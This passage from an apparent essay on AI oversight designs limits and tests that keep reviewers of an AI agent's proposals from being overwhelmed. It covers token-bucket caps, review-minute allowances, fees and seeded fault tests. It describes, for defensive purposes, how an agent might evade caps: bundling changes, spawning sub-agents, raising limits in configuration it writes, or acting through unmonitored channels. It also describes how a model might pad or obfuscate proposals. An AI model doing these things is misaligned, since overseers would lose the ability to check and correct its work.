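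The congestion also affects people who did not cause it. Nasdaq divided its stocks at random among six data channels, and Ye, Yao and Gai (2012) found in *The Externality of High Frequency Trading* that heavy message traffic in one stock could slow trading in others on the same channel, but not in stocks on different channels. They also found that when trading technology became faster, cancellations rose from 26 to 32 per completed order, with no real improvement in liquidity or prices. Separate queues would limit this kind of damage in a review team, as they would in the overloaded appeals courts.

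### Why the rules shouldn't depend on intent

The New York investigators had internal documents but still did not find that the broadband companies that paid for the campaign had "direct knowledge of fraud". The companies had therefore not broken state law and were not held responsible for the fakes, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. The contractors who supplied the names had claimed that those people had agreed to take part. Three of the contractors paid $4.4 million in fines.

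Data alone can be even less conclusive. In *High-Frequency Quoting*, Hasbrouck studied rapid changes in stock quotes and concluded that competition explained them better than stuffing by a single trader. Competing traders repeatedly outbid each other by small amounts until one pulls back. Each trader can be acting normally while together they produce a burst of messages.

An AI proposer may flood reviewers without intending to. Training for approval can teach a model to pad its proposals, and a judge may barely be able to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest but difficult one. Both use up the reviewer's time. A rule against only deliberate flooding would therefore miss much of the harm, and people would argue about motives each time someone invoked it. Intent still matters when people decide on punishment or whether to keep using a model.

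A rule can remove the reward instead, as happened on Regulations.gov, the US government's site for public comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026) and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants that had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site then deleted the question from the form, without having to establish who had inflated which count, or why.

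Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that agencies focus on the substance of the distinct arguments. A million copies of one argument should then count as one argument, but someone still has to find the other arguments among the copies.

### Size limits and the burden of proof

Limiting the size of each proposal makes it harder to bury a fault, and the original debate method does this by keeping statements short. But if a team accepts no more than 300 changed lines at a time, an honest proposer must split a 3,000-line change into at least ten parts, and a fault that depends on two of them may not be visible in either. Some work, such as a database migration, can't be split safely. The limit also works only if the team caps the number of submissions, since a proposer could otherwise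 replace one huge change with a hundred small ones. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because five dense lines can take longer to check than 500 lines of renaming.

Requiring the proposer to supply evidence shifts work away from the reviewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in code review, it is often easier to estimate where bugs are likely than to find one. The reviewer can then ask for tests of those parts and withhold approval until the tests together make the change convincing. The evidence should count towards the size limit, because otherwise the proposer could flood the reviewer with trivial tests.

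This duty is hardest to meet for people and systems whose knowledge comes from experience. An engineer may rightly be 90% sure that a design will fail under heavy use without being able to prove it to an outsider. Barnes and Christiano think such cases are far more common than cases where an expert can write an argument that a layperson could verify in a reasonable time. When no such argument is available, a team can accept a small trial as evidence if the action is reversible.

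The strictest rule is to refuse any proposal the reviewer can't check in the allotted time. In the model of strategic complexity, the proposer then gains nothing by confusing a trusting approver. But the rule also rejects sound proposals that are difficult to check, which may include a repair to a failing system. In the running example, the team could set aside 6 of its 60 hours for 45-minute reviews of difficult proposals. That would cover eight a day and displace 24 ordinary reviews. If the proposer has to choose which eight, it can't get more review time by making every proposal complicated.

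### Fees and lost privileges

Fees make a proposer bear some of the cost of bad submissions. Suppose it gains $G$ from an approval and pays $F$ for a refusal. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is greater than

$$\frac{F}{F+G}.$$

With a fee of twice the gain, the chance of approval has to exceed 67% for a proposal to be worth submitting. A faulty proposal with a 20% chance no longer qualifies, while a routine sound one with a 95% chance still does. But if reviewers approve only 60% of sound proposals in a difficult area, the fee deters those too. A lower fee would make them worth submitting again, along with some of the faulty ones.

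Fees can also have side effects. *What do we know about high frequency trading* supports charging for excessive messages if they impose costs on others, but warns that a tax on messages could lower share prices and make them more volatile. Barnes and Christiano used a narrower penalty in their debates. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so they made debaters give up a little of their score to choose where the argument went next. The debate ended when neither debater was willing to do so.

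An AI agent has no money, so a team that wants to penalize it would have to charge the company that runs it, lower its score in training, or take away privileges such as automatic approval for small changes. Losing privileges most affects newcomers and agents that take on hard work. An agent that repairs login systems will have more proposals refused than one that fixes typos, so the team should compare its record only with those of agents doing similar work.

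Penalising every refusal during training could also make the original problem worse by giving the model even more incentive to please the reviewer. It might learn to hide doubts or avoid difficult tasks. Penalising only faults that people confirm later avoids rewarding work that just looks good, but the penalty comes after the damage, and people may never find a well-hidden fault.

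## Limiting how fast an AI system may submit proposals

A rate limit caps how many proposals reach reviewers in a given period, so reviewers can keep to their standard however fast the AI system works. It acts before reviewers see a proposal, whereas a fee or a lost privilege takes effect only after someone has spent time on a bad one. However, a rate limit delays sound proposals along with faulty ones, because nobody has examined either yet.

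### How the main designs work

A *fixed cap*, such as 192 proposals a day, is easy to understand, and software can enforce it with a counter. But an AI system can use up a day's allowance in a minute, so it could submit 192 proposals just before midnight and another 192 just after, leaving reviewers with 384 in the morning. Hourly caps prevent this, but a system that had nothing to submit in the morning can't use that allowance in the afternoon.

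A *token bucket* allows short bursts while limiting the long-run rate. (Its tokens are permits to submit, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that language models read.) The bucket holds at most $b$ permits, the burst size, and gains $r$ permits an hour, the refill rate, until it is full. Each submission uses one permit, and a proposer with an empty bucket has to wait. In any period of $t$ hours, it can therefore submit at most

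$$b + rt.$$

The ten reviewers in the running example can decide 40 proposals an hour during their six-hour day. Suppose the bucket holds 20 permits and gains 32 an hour. If an agent submits 20 proposals at once and then uses every new permit, it adds 32 an hour while the reviewers clear 40, so the backlog disappears after two and a half hours. As long as reviews take about 15 minutes, each proposal gets a decision within roughly half an hour. With a burst size of 120, some decisions would take three hours.

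A *limit on unfinished items* caps how many proposals can be open at once. Suppose an agent may have 60 open proposals and always uses its full allowance. If reviewers decide 40 an hour, each proposal takes an hour and a half on average, by Little's law. If half the reviewers are away, decisions fall to 20 an hour and so do submissions, without anyone changing a setting. But if reviewers approve proposals without reading them, places free up faster and the agent submits more. Adding a fixed cap on submissions per hour keeps the agent from exceeding a set rate when this happens.

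With *automatic slowing*, the permitted rate falls as the queue grows. For example, the gate might allow

$$a\left(1-\frac{Q}{Q_{\max}}\right)$$

proposals an hour, where $a$ is the top rate, $Q$ the current queue and $Q_{\max}$ the length at which submissions stop. If the agent could submit 167 an hour (1,000 in a six-hour day) and $Q_{\max}$ is 100, the queue settles at 76, where the permitted rate matches the reviewers' 40 an hour. The queue stops growing, but the reviewers have no spare time. Setting the top rate at 32 an hour would give them some. Reid and colleagues suggest pausing low-priority agents when reviewers have too much to do, which leaves room for more important work.

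A *compulsory waiting period* can set a minimum gap between submissions. Spreading 192 proposals evenly over six hours means one every 112.5 seconds, with no bursts. A waiting period can also apply after submission. Markets Media described a European plan to make stock orders stay open for at least 500 milliseconds, which would have stopped traders from cancelling them almost immediately. Delaying when an AI system's proposals take effect gives reviewers time to object, but it doesn't reduce the number of proposals they have to read.

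### Deriving the cap from review capacity

A team can find its cap by multiplying its review capacity by the load ratio it wants. The reviewers in the running example can examine 240 proposals a day, so at a target load ratio of 0.8,

$$\text{cap} = 0.8 \times 240 = 192 \text{ proposals a day.}$$

The remaining 12 hours of review time leave room for busy periods, absences and unusually long reviews. This room is needed because waits grow steeply as reviewers near full capacity. If several agents share the same reviewers, the limit of 192 proposals a day applies to all of them combined. The AI system in the example would have to drop or postpone 808 of its 1,000 daily proposals.

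The cap can be much higher if an AI reviewer screens proposals first, because people then see only those it escalates. Let $C_H$ be the number of proposals people can review in a day, $e$ the share escalated to them, $C_A$ the number the AI reviewer can check, and $\rho^*$ the target load ratio. The daily number of proposals $N$ must satisfy

$$N \le \frac{\rho^* C_H}{e} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \le \rho^* C_A.$$

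With auto mode's two checks, about 1.2% of proposals reach people, so the ten reviewers could support about 15,700 proposals a day. But the AI reviewer's budget of 12 million tokens covers only about 1,260 checks, at an average of 9,500 tokens each. At a load ratio of 0.8, the cap is about 1,010 proposals, just enough for the original 1,000.

Buying more tokens would raise this cap, but more faults would get through. About 1.7 of every 1,000 proposals are faulty and pass both checks. At 15,700 proposals a day, about 27 faulty ones would take effect daily even though no reviewer was overloaded. The team therefore also needs to decide how many missed faults it will accept. If a share $p$ of proposals is faulty, the miss rate is $m$, and the team accepts at most $M$ missed faults a day,

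$$N \le \frac{M}{p\,m}.$$

| Constraint | Most proposals per day |
|---|---|
| People review every proposal | 192 |
| People review only what the AI reviewer escalates | 15,700 |
| People also audit 5% of the proposals it passes | 3,100 |
| The AI reviewer has 12 million tokens a day | 1,010 |
| At most two faults a day get past the AI reviewer | 1,180 |

The cap is the lowest figure among the constraints that apply. The figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 670 to 2,200 because auto mode's miss rate is so uncertain. The team should recalculate the cap whenever the proposer or the AI reviewer changes.

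### Grant applications and research papers

Funders and conferences have recently limited submissions for much the same reasons. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round. The limit covers resubmissions and revisions, which also take reviewers' time, but exempts a few types of grant, including those for conferences. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, each application counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council is scheduled to review it, rather than the year in which it is submitted.

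NIH expected its cap to affect relatively few investigators. Such a cap stops extreme cases, but it may do little about growth in the number of applicants. AI conferences show the same weakness. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists six conferences that limited each author to between 7 and 25 papers in 2025. CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced its limit of 25 that year. Its submissions still rose by 24% in 2026 to a record 16,092, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026), though they might have risen even more without the cap.

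To address its shortage of reviewers more directly, the machine-learning conference ICLR limits each author to 20 papers for 2027 and allows them only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest about half as often as papers by programme committee members. Rejecting all of them would have excluded some excellent work.

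The organisers set the 20-paper limit high because junior researchers in large groups often can't control how many papers their supervisor's name appears on. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and the organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many papers. They plan to publish data on the limit's effects.

Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have more limited checks but face similar growth. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computing, received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026. arXiv lets each author make two new submissions a month and have three active at once, which combines a fixed cap with a limit on unfinished items. After a paper's fifth version, its authors may replace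 it only once a week. An AI system that keeps revising refused proposals would need a similar limit.

### Reports of security flaws

Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In June 2026, Apple capped the number of reports each researcher could have open, after a surge of reports based on AI findings that nobody had checked. Researchers who reach the cap must wait 30 days, but they can ask for a higher quota. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) attributes the overload partly to Apple's reliance on people to check most reports.

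The cap soon blocked a report of a real flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. One of them could expose protected data or let an attacker create files with full system privileges, but Bynario had reached its limit and couldn't report it (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Apple later contacted the company, fixed the flaw and credited Bynario's founder. By then the case was, or was about to become, a news story, so it doesn't show that an ordinary researcher's request for a higher limit would have worked as well.

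Apple has another limit that depends on quality. If someone repeatedly submits invalid reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days. It makes an exception for reports that include a *target flag*, a piece of data that shows the researcher got past a particular protection. Because the flag works like a certificate, Apple can quickly confirm the report's central claim, even if the researcher has a poor record.

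Bug-bounty platforms, which handle reports for many companies, adjust limits to each researcher's record. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* says new accounts can have only one report awaiting review and can submit at most six a week. These limits last at least seven days and end once more than half of the account's reports have proved accurate. Established accounts that fall below 50% accuracy are also limited to six a week. On HackerOne, researchers who don't meet a company's quality requirement get three trial reports to use across all such companies. This allowance works like a token bucket, except that successful reports, rather than time, can refill it.

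Other programmes have changed the rewards. GitHub (2026) now pays fixed amounts, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as part of a shift towards quality over quantity. The curl project, whose maintainers were already struggling with AI-written reports, stopped paying on 1 February 2026. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Their quality had improved, with 15 to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, at or above the rate before AI-written reports surged. Removing the reward may have discouraged careless submitters, but AI tools had also improved and the project had changed reporting platforms. The better reports didn't relieve the maintainers, because genuine flaws take time to confirm and fix.

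In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports for a month, the strictest possible limit. Stenberg (2026) reported in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers recovered their energy and returned to neglected work. No emergency arose, and paying customers kept their support. Ordinary issues and code changes built up during the break, but the backlog returned to normal soon afterwards.

The maintainers feared they would receive many saved-up reports when they reopened, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week, including one confirmed low-severity flaw. Some reporters may have lost interest or turned to other projects, and reports to other projects he works on had barely slowed. Nobody knows whether attackers found flaws that would otherwise have been reported that month. The pause shows that a review team can recover from overload, but a single month-long pause is weak evidence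 that pauses are safe.

### Charging traders for too many orders

Stock exchanges provide the best measurements of the effects of limits. Several exchanges charge a fee to traders who submit many orders for each completed trade. The Oslo exchange set the threshold at 70 orders per trade each month. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard compare the fee to a congestion charge, which makes drivers consider the delays they cause others.

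In an earlier version of the study, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2016) found that traders under the fee placed fewer orders per trade and made each order larger. Trading costs and price volatility barely changed. They credit the fee's design, which was meant to encourage orders that help other people trade. They contrast this with Italy and Canada, where similar rules came with worse trading conditions. The evidence on Italy is mixed, though, since *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* found that the Italian penalty had no meaningful effect.

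India introduced such a fee twice. *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?* (2022) found that a fee on all orders reduced the number of orders per trade and improved the market. A fee that applied only to algorithmic orders, and exempted those close to the latest price, had little effect. Exemptions can protect useful activity, as Oslo intended, but they can also exclude so much that the rule has little effect. Traders also pay for their orders and respond to costs, so an AI agent with no stake in the fee could react differently.

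### Ways round a cap

An AI system might respond to a cap on the number of proposals by making each one larger, as happened with orders in Oslo. If it combines five code changes in each proposal, it can submit 960 changes a day within a cap of 192 proposals, almost as many changes as before. If each combined proposal takes 75 minutes to review, the reviewers can handle only 48 a day, and their load ratio is 4.0 instead of the intended 0.8. Combining orders did no obvious harm in Oslo, but a fault can be harder to find when code changes are combined.

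A size limit makes bundling harder, but length is a poor measure of how long a review takes. The team could instead give the agent a daily allowance of 2,880 review minutes, enough for 192 reviews of 15 minutes. After each review, the gate would subtract the time it took. A bundle that took 75 minutes would use as much of the allowance as five ordinary proposals, and so would a short change that was just as hard to understand. The agent would gain nothing by padding its work. Reviewers would have to time themselves honestly, and a rushed review would leave the agent with more of its allowance, so the team should still cap the number of proposals.

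Proposers sometimes split one piece of work into many submissions. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe authors who submit many papers with small variations on the same theme. The conference now requires related papers by the same author to cite and discuss each other, and may reject all of an author's papers for a violation. ICLR (2025) had earlier found possible cases of this, including papers that a language model might have reworded. A loose cap on submissions does little to stop splitting if each accepted part earns a separate reward.

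A proposer can also get round an individual cap by using more than one identity. ICLR acknowledges that its limit on papers without a qualified reviewer gives senior researchers a reason to sell or trade authorship on work they didn't do. Bugcrowd requires people to verify their identity before joining its paid programmes. An AI agent could get round a cap more easily than a person could, by starting extra sessions or sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many sub-agents run at once and the total resources they use. A sub-agent's proposals should also count against its parent's allowance, and the team should keep an overall cap in case someone adds more parent agents.

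Caps on individuals are hard to apply when several contribute to the same proposal. Suppose three authors each write one paper with each of the other two, and the cap is one paper per author. Every author is then on two of the three papers. If one paper is kept, one author has none, and if two are kept, one author is over the cap. Cao and colleagues prove that with three or more authors, no method can always reduce every author exactly to the cap without taking papers from someone who was entitled to keep them. For a team of AI agents, counting each proposal once against the organisation or project that runs them can avoid this problem.

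Work can also move to a channel that has no limit. During curl's pause, one vulnerability report reached Stenberg's private email, and he ignored it. The software project Node.js set a minimum reputation score for reports through HackerOne, but it invites people below that score to contact its security team by direct message. This keeps a route open for important findings, though it could also move the work somewhere harder to count. Similarly, an AI agent might edit files directly if only shell commands need approval. A cap on approval requests is therefore safe only if the sandbox blocks every other way of causing the same effect, or the gate counts those actions too.

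### Who should control the limit

In the examples above, the organisation that receives the proposals or runs the market sets the limit. HackerOne lets each company choose whether a researcher may have one, two or three trial reports open, and its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* recommends stricter entry requirements for teams that can handle fewer reports. Apple's researchers can ask for a higher quota, but Apple decides whether to grant it.

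The same separation is harder to keep when AI systems check each other. An agent that coordinates a project may write the configuration for its sub-agents and reviewers. If that configuration contains the limit, the agent can raise it. The gate should therefore count submissions in software that the proposer's account can't change, and the limit should still apply when the agent restarts or creates another agent.

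An AI reviewer shouldn't have full control of the limit either. It may share the proposer's underlying model and make the same mistakes, or its developers may have trained it to keep work moving. It could safely be allowed to lower the limit when its queue grows, as long as only a person can raise the limit above the approved level. That person should be accountable for the harm from missed faults, because a manager accountable only for the agent's output would have a reason to keep raising the limit.

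The AI reviewer also creates work for people whenever it escalates a proposal. If people can handle 192 escalations a day, the system needs a rule for any beyond that. Letting the AI reviewer decide these alone would leave it with the hard cases when people are busiest. Holding them and slowing the original proposer would keep the load within what people can examine. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and pause a workflow. Without this authority, reviewers who notice they are overloaded may have to wait for someone else to act.

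### What delay costs

The main objection to a cap is that it holds back far more good work than bad. In the running example, carefully reviewing 192 proposals lets through about 0.2 faults a day, compared with 5.8 when the team rushes through all 1,000. But the cap also holds back about 800 acceptable proposals. If a missed fault takes five hours to repair, the cap saves about 28 hours of repair work a day, which is about two minutes for each acceptable proposal it holds back, and almost any useful change is worth more than that.

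If a missed fault causes 500 hours of damage, the saving rises to three and a half hours per proposal, and the cap is much easier to justify. A strict cap therefore suits severe or irreversible actions better than easily repaired changes. The calculation also assumes that the cap removes proposals at random. An agent that submits its most valuable work first would lose less value, although it may not know which work that is.

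Competition makes it harder for a company to limit its agents, because it may then release products later than a rival that doesn't. If the rival's missed faults mostly harm the rival itself, repairs and outages will offset some of its advantage. If they mostly harm customers or the public, the rival can keep its advantage, and voluntary limits are unlikely to last. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage of limiting agents, but it would be hard to write because companies' review capacities and risks differ so much.

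According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These limits wouldn't restrict how many proposals an existing system could submit, so a system could still overwhelm its reviewers even if its capabilities stayed the same.

Emergencies are the hardest case, because a repair may be most urgent when the queue is longest. Before curl's pause, the organisation that oversees the numbering of software flaws told the maintainers that its rules required a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. The maintainers paused anyway, reasoning that the organisation could handle an emergency itself. No emergency occurred, but a project whose failure could endanger people shouldn't assume that none will.

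Ticong suggests faster review for reproducible reports from researchers with a good record. A team could similarly reserve part of its spare capacity for urgent proposals. In the running example, reserving 12 of the 48 spare reviews would set aside three hours a day. The agent would have a reason to call everything urgent, so a person or an independent alarm should decide when to use the reserved reviews. An urgent proposal could go to the front of the queue but would still need a careful review. Requests to stop an agent or cut off its access could be exempt from the cap if stopping halfway wouldn't leave the system in a worse state.

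## Testing whether review still catches errors

A cap on submissions protects review only if reviewers use the time it gives them. In the running example, a cap of 192 proposals a day leaves time for a careful 15-minute review of each, but reviewers who spend one minute on each could produce the same list of approvals. The team can use seeded tests to distinguish these cases because it knows which proposals contain a planted fault.

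Every day, airports test whether their baggage screeners still catch threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the alarm button, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

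### Running a seeded test

The airport routine needs only a few changes to work at an approval gate:

1. Someone outside the review team takes a fault from a private collection and puts it into a copy of an ordinary proposal. The original waits.
2. The copy joins the normal queue under the usual proposer's name. Software that neither the proposer nor the reviewer can change blocks it from taking effect, whatever the reviewer answers.
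3. The reviewer decides. A refusal or escalation counts as a catch only if the reviewer points to the planted fault.
4. The gate reveals the test and presents the original for a fresh decision.
5. The team records the result with the kind of fault, the length of the proposal and the state of the queue, and keeps it out of the proposer's training data.

For permission prompts, the team need only change the displayed text, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Code takes more care because a colleague or another agent could copy a faulty change before anyone reveals the test. The faulty code should therefore stay in a separate repository that nobody builds on.

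A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault, so the team also needs to measure false alarms on proposals it knows to be sound. The airport in the 2025 study couldn't do this because its system counted only total rejected bags, and screeners rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Reviewers should know that some proposals are tests, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' output, but warn that monitoring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance.

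### How reviewers learn to spot the tests

A test measures reviewers' attention only if it looks like their real work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 test images from their own airport, in which software had inserted a threat. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

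These flaws had little effect on scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers showed the images to 83 other screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to detect. They estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate on tests would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

A planted bug could stand out, for example because its style differs from the agent's or because the change lacks the usual test results. Real faults that once got past reviewers are probably the best source of new tests. Each fault must be planted somewhere plausible, and a moderate-sized change offers more such places than a three-line fix.

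Reviewers may also recognise a test fault they have seen before. Over the four years of the 2025 airport study, screeners caught a growing share of the test images, while the airport replaced as little as a tenth of its images each year. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. A team can find out by comparing how often its reviewers catch new faults and reused ones. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

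Tests can create a bad habit. A screener who raises an alarm and learns it wasn't a test may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Airports therefore also send people through security with real prohibited items, to test how well staff search the bag as well as how well they read the image.

### What 50 tests can show

Suppose the team in the running example plants 50 faults a month. That is 1.3% of its 3,840 proposals, and reviewing them takes about 12 of the team's 1,200 hours. Reviewers catch 40, or 80%. If the true catch rate is $p$, chance alone will move the monthly result up or down, so the team needs a range of plausible values. With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

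$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which runs from 67% to 89%. The reviewers could be missing one fault in nine or one in three.

A month of tests can therefore reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline. Suppose the team decides in advance to act whenever reviewers catch 33 or fewer of the 50:

| True catch rate | Chance that a month's result leads to action |
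|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 60% | 84% |

A stricter rule would detect a fall to 70% sooner but also raise more false alarms. An 80% chance of detecting that fall requires about 290 tests before it and 290 after, or six months of tests on each side.

Judging individual reviewers takes longer still. Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners to find how many tests a fair comparison needs. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 tests per person, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. With five tests per reviewer a month, the team in the running example would need more than three years to reach 214. The number of tests it needs depends on how much its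 reviewers differ, but the team should use monthly results to judge the process, not to rank people.

Seeded scores reflect real performance, at least for comparing screeners. Screeners with higher scores also did better in 1,184 covert tests with real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the seeded score. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower share than in the seeded tests. Reviewers who catch 80% of planted faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

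### Whether the tests improve review

Planting faults makes them more common, which could by itself make reviewers more alert. In the running example, planting 50 a month would raise the share of proposals that are faulty from 1% to about 2.3%.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. Adding 50 known targets to a block of ordinary trials increased the share of real targets that students found, with almost no extra false alarms. But when students searched for two letters and the known targets were always the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because their eyes went first to shapes like the letter they had seen most often in the tests, and they didn't inspect more of the screen. So a team that plants only destructive commands may not make its reviewers any better at noticing data leaks.

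Other experiments found that tests mainly make people more willing to raise an alarm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people miss fewer rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets are a better use of time than a second reader by comparing two arrangements with the same workload. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on planted targets with feedback, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve readers' ability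 to tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe had hoped to support a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

The participants were young adults looking for letters and blurred discs, so the result may not hold for radiologists. More false alarms can also be acceptable when a missed fault does far more damage. But the evidence is stronger for using seeded tests to measure how well reviewers catch errors than for using them to help reviewers catch more, and a few dozen tests a month are enough for measurement.

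### Signs in the ordinary records

Between tests, a team can watch figures that its software already collects. Each could be a sign of declining attention, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Change | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | The proposer makes fewer mistakes | A second reviewer examines a random sample of approvals without seeing the verdicts |
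| Time per item falls | Practice, or easier proposals | Compare proposals of similar difficulty, and compare catch rates in fast and slow reviews |
| Comments per review fall | There is less to criticise, or discussion has moved elsewhere | Count comments on planted faults, and look in the other channels |
| Independent reviewers disagree more | They accept different levels of risk | Each lists the faults and likely effects before giving a verdict |
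| More faults turn up later | More proposals, or better monitoring | Count faults per 1,000 approvals over the same number of days, with the same monitoring |

Reviewers can speed up without missing more errors. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the experts read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, but they found as many cancers as before and sent fewer healthy women for further tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time still rises with the complexity of the agent's work, which is more telling than speed alone. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a typo fix and two on an 800-line change probably isn't reading the larger change.

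Approval rates also need careful interpretation. Yu and colleagues found that approval of agents' code on GitHub rose over time. They checked whether later changes were smaller, but the median size had stayed flat, so that is unlikely to explain the rise. They suggest a second look when one reviewer approves many changes in a row. In the running example, however, even a perfect reviewer approves 99% of proposals and has a 37% chance of approving any given 100 without a refusal. A long run of approvals is therefore a reason to check a reviewer's work, but only weak evidence that they have stopped reading.

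Reviewers can disagree because their values differ, as well as because their attention lapses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model label actions in three roles. Labels from the cautious and compliance-minded roles agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.71), but those from the pragmatic role agreed much less with either. All three roles had the same information, and fatigue played no part. Agreement can also mislead, because two reviewers who approve everything will always agree.

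If two reviewers list the faults they find separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If that is also the second reviewer's catch rate for all faults, there are about $10 \div \tfrac{2}{3} = 15$ in total. The two found 14 between them, so about one remains. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults.

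Any of these figures becomes less useful once reviewers have a reason to improve it. Reviewers can leave the window open longer if their manager tracks review time, or write more comments if their manager counts them.

### Testing AI reviewers and new proposers

The team can test an AI reviewer outside the live queue, running hundreds of faults through it and varying one condition at a time. Earlier evidence suggests that longer input, a smaller token budget and a stronger proposer can each raise an AI reviewer's miss rate.

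For the running example, the team could test a baseline, two longer inputs, two smaller budgets and a stronger proposer. A seventh condition should combine the longest input, the smallest budget and the stronger proposer, because problems can compound. With 100 faults in each condition and an average of 50,000 tokens per review, the tests would use 35 million tokens, about three times the daily budget. Reviewing sound versions of the same proposals as well, to measure false alarms, would double that.

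Testing with the same faults each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faults and a new version catches 70. With two different sets of faults, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. With the same 100 faults, the team can look only at the verdicts that changed. If the new version misses 15 faults that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

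Results for one configuration don't carry over to another. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a stronger model at its best setting could safely let a few actions run, while a weaker one had to send everything to a person. The difference was modest, but repeated runs of the weaker model gave almost identical scores. A team should retest when it changes the reviewer's model, instructions or budget. It should also occasionally plant a fault in the live queue to confirm that the system in use is the one it tested.

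After upgrading the proposer, a team should test both its human and AI reviewers again, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to see. Half of the tests could reuse faults from the old proposer, and half could use faults from the new one's trial work. If reviewers still catch the old faults but miss the new ones, the new faults are harder to catch. If they miss more of both kinds than before, the reviewers have probably become less careful, or the AI reviewer has changed. Faults from trial work are still an easy sample, since someone had to find them before they could be used in a test. Until the team has the results, it can hold the new proposer to a lower cap.

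### When a result crosses the threshold

The team should decide how it will respond to a bad month before one happens, as with the rule of 33 catches out of 50, so that it acts instead of debating whether the result was bad luck.

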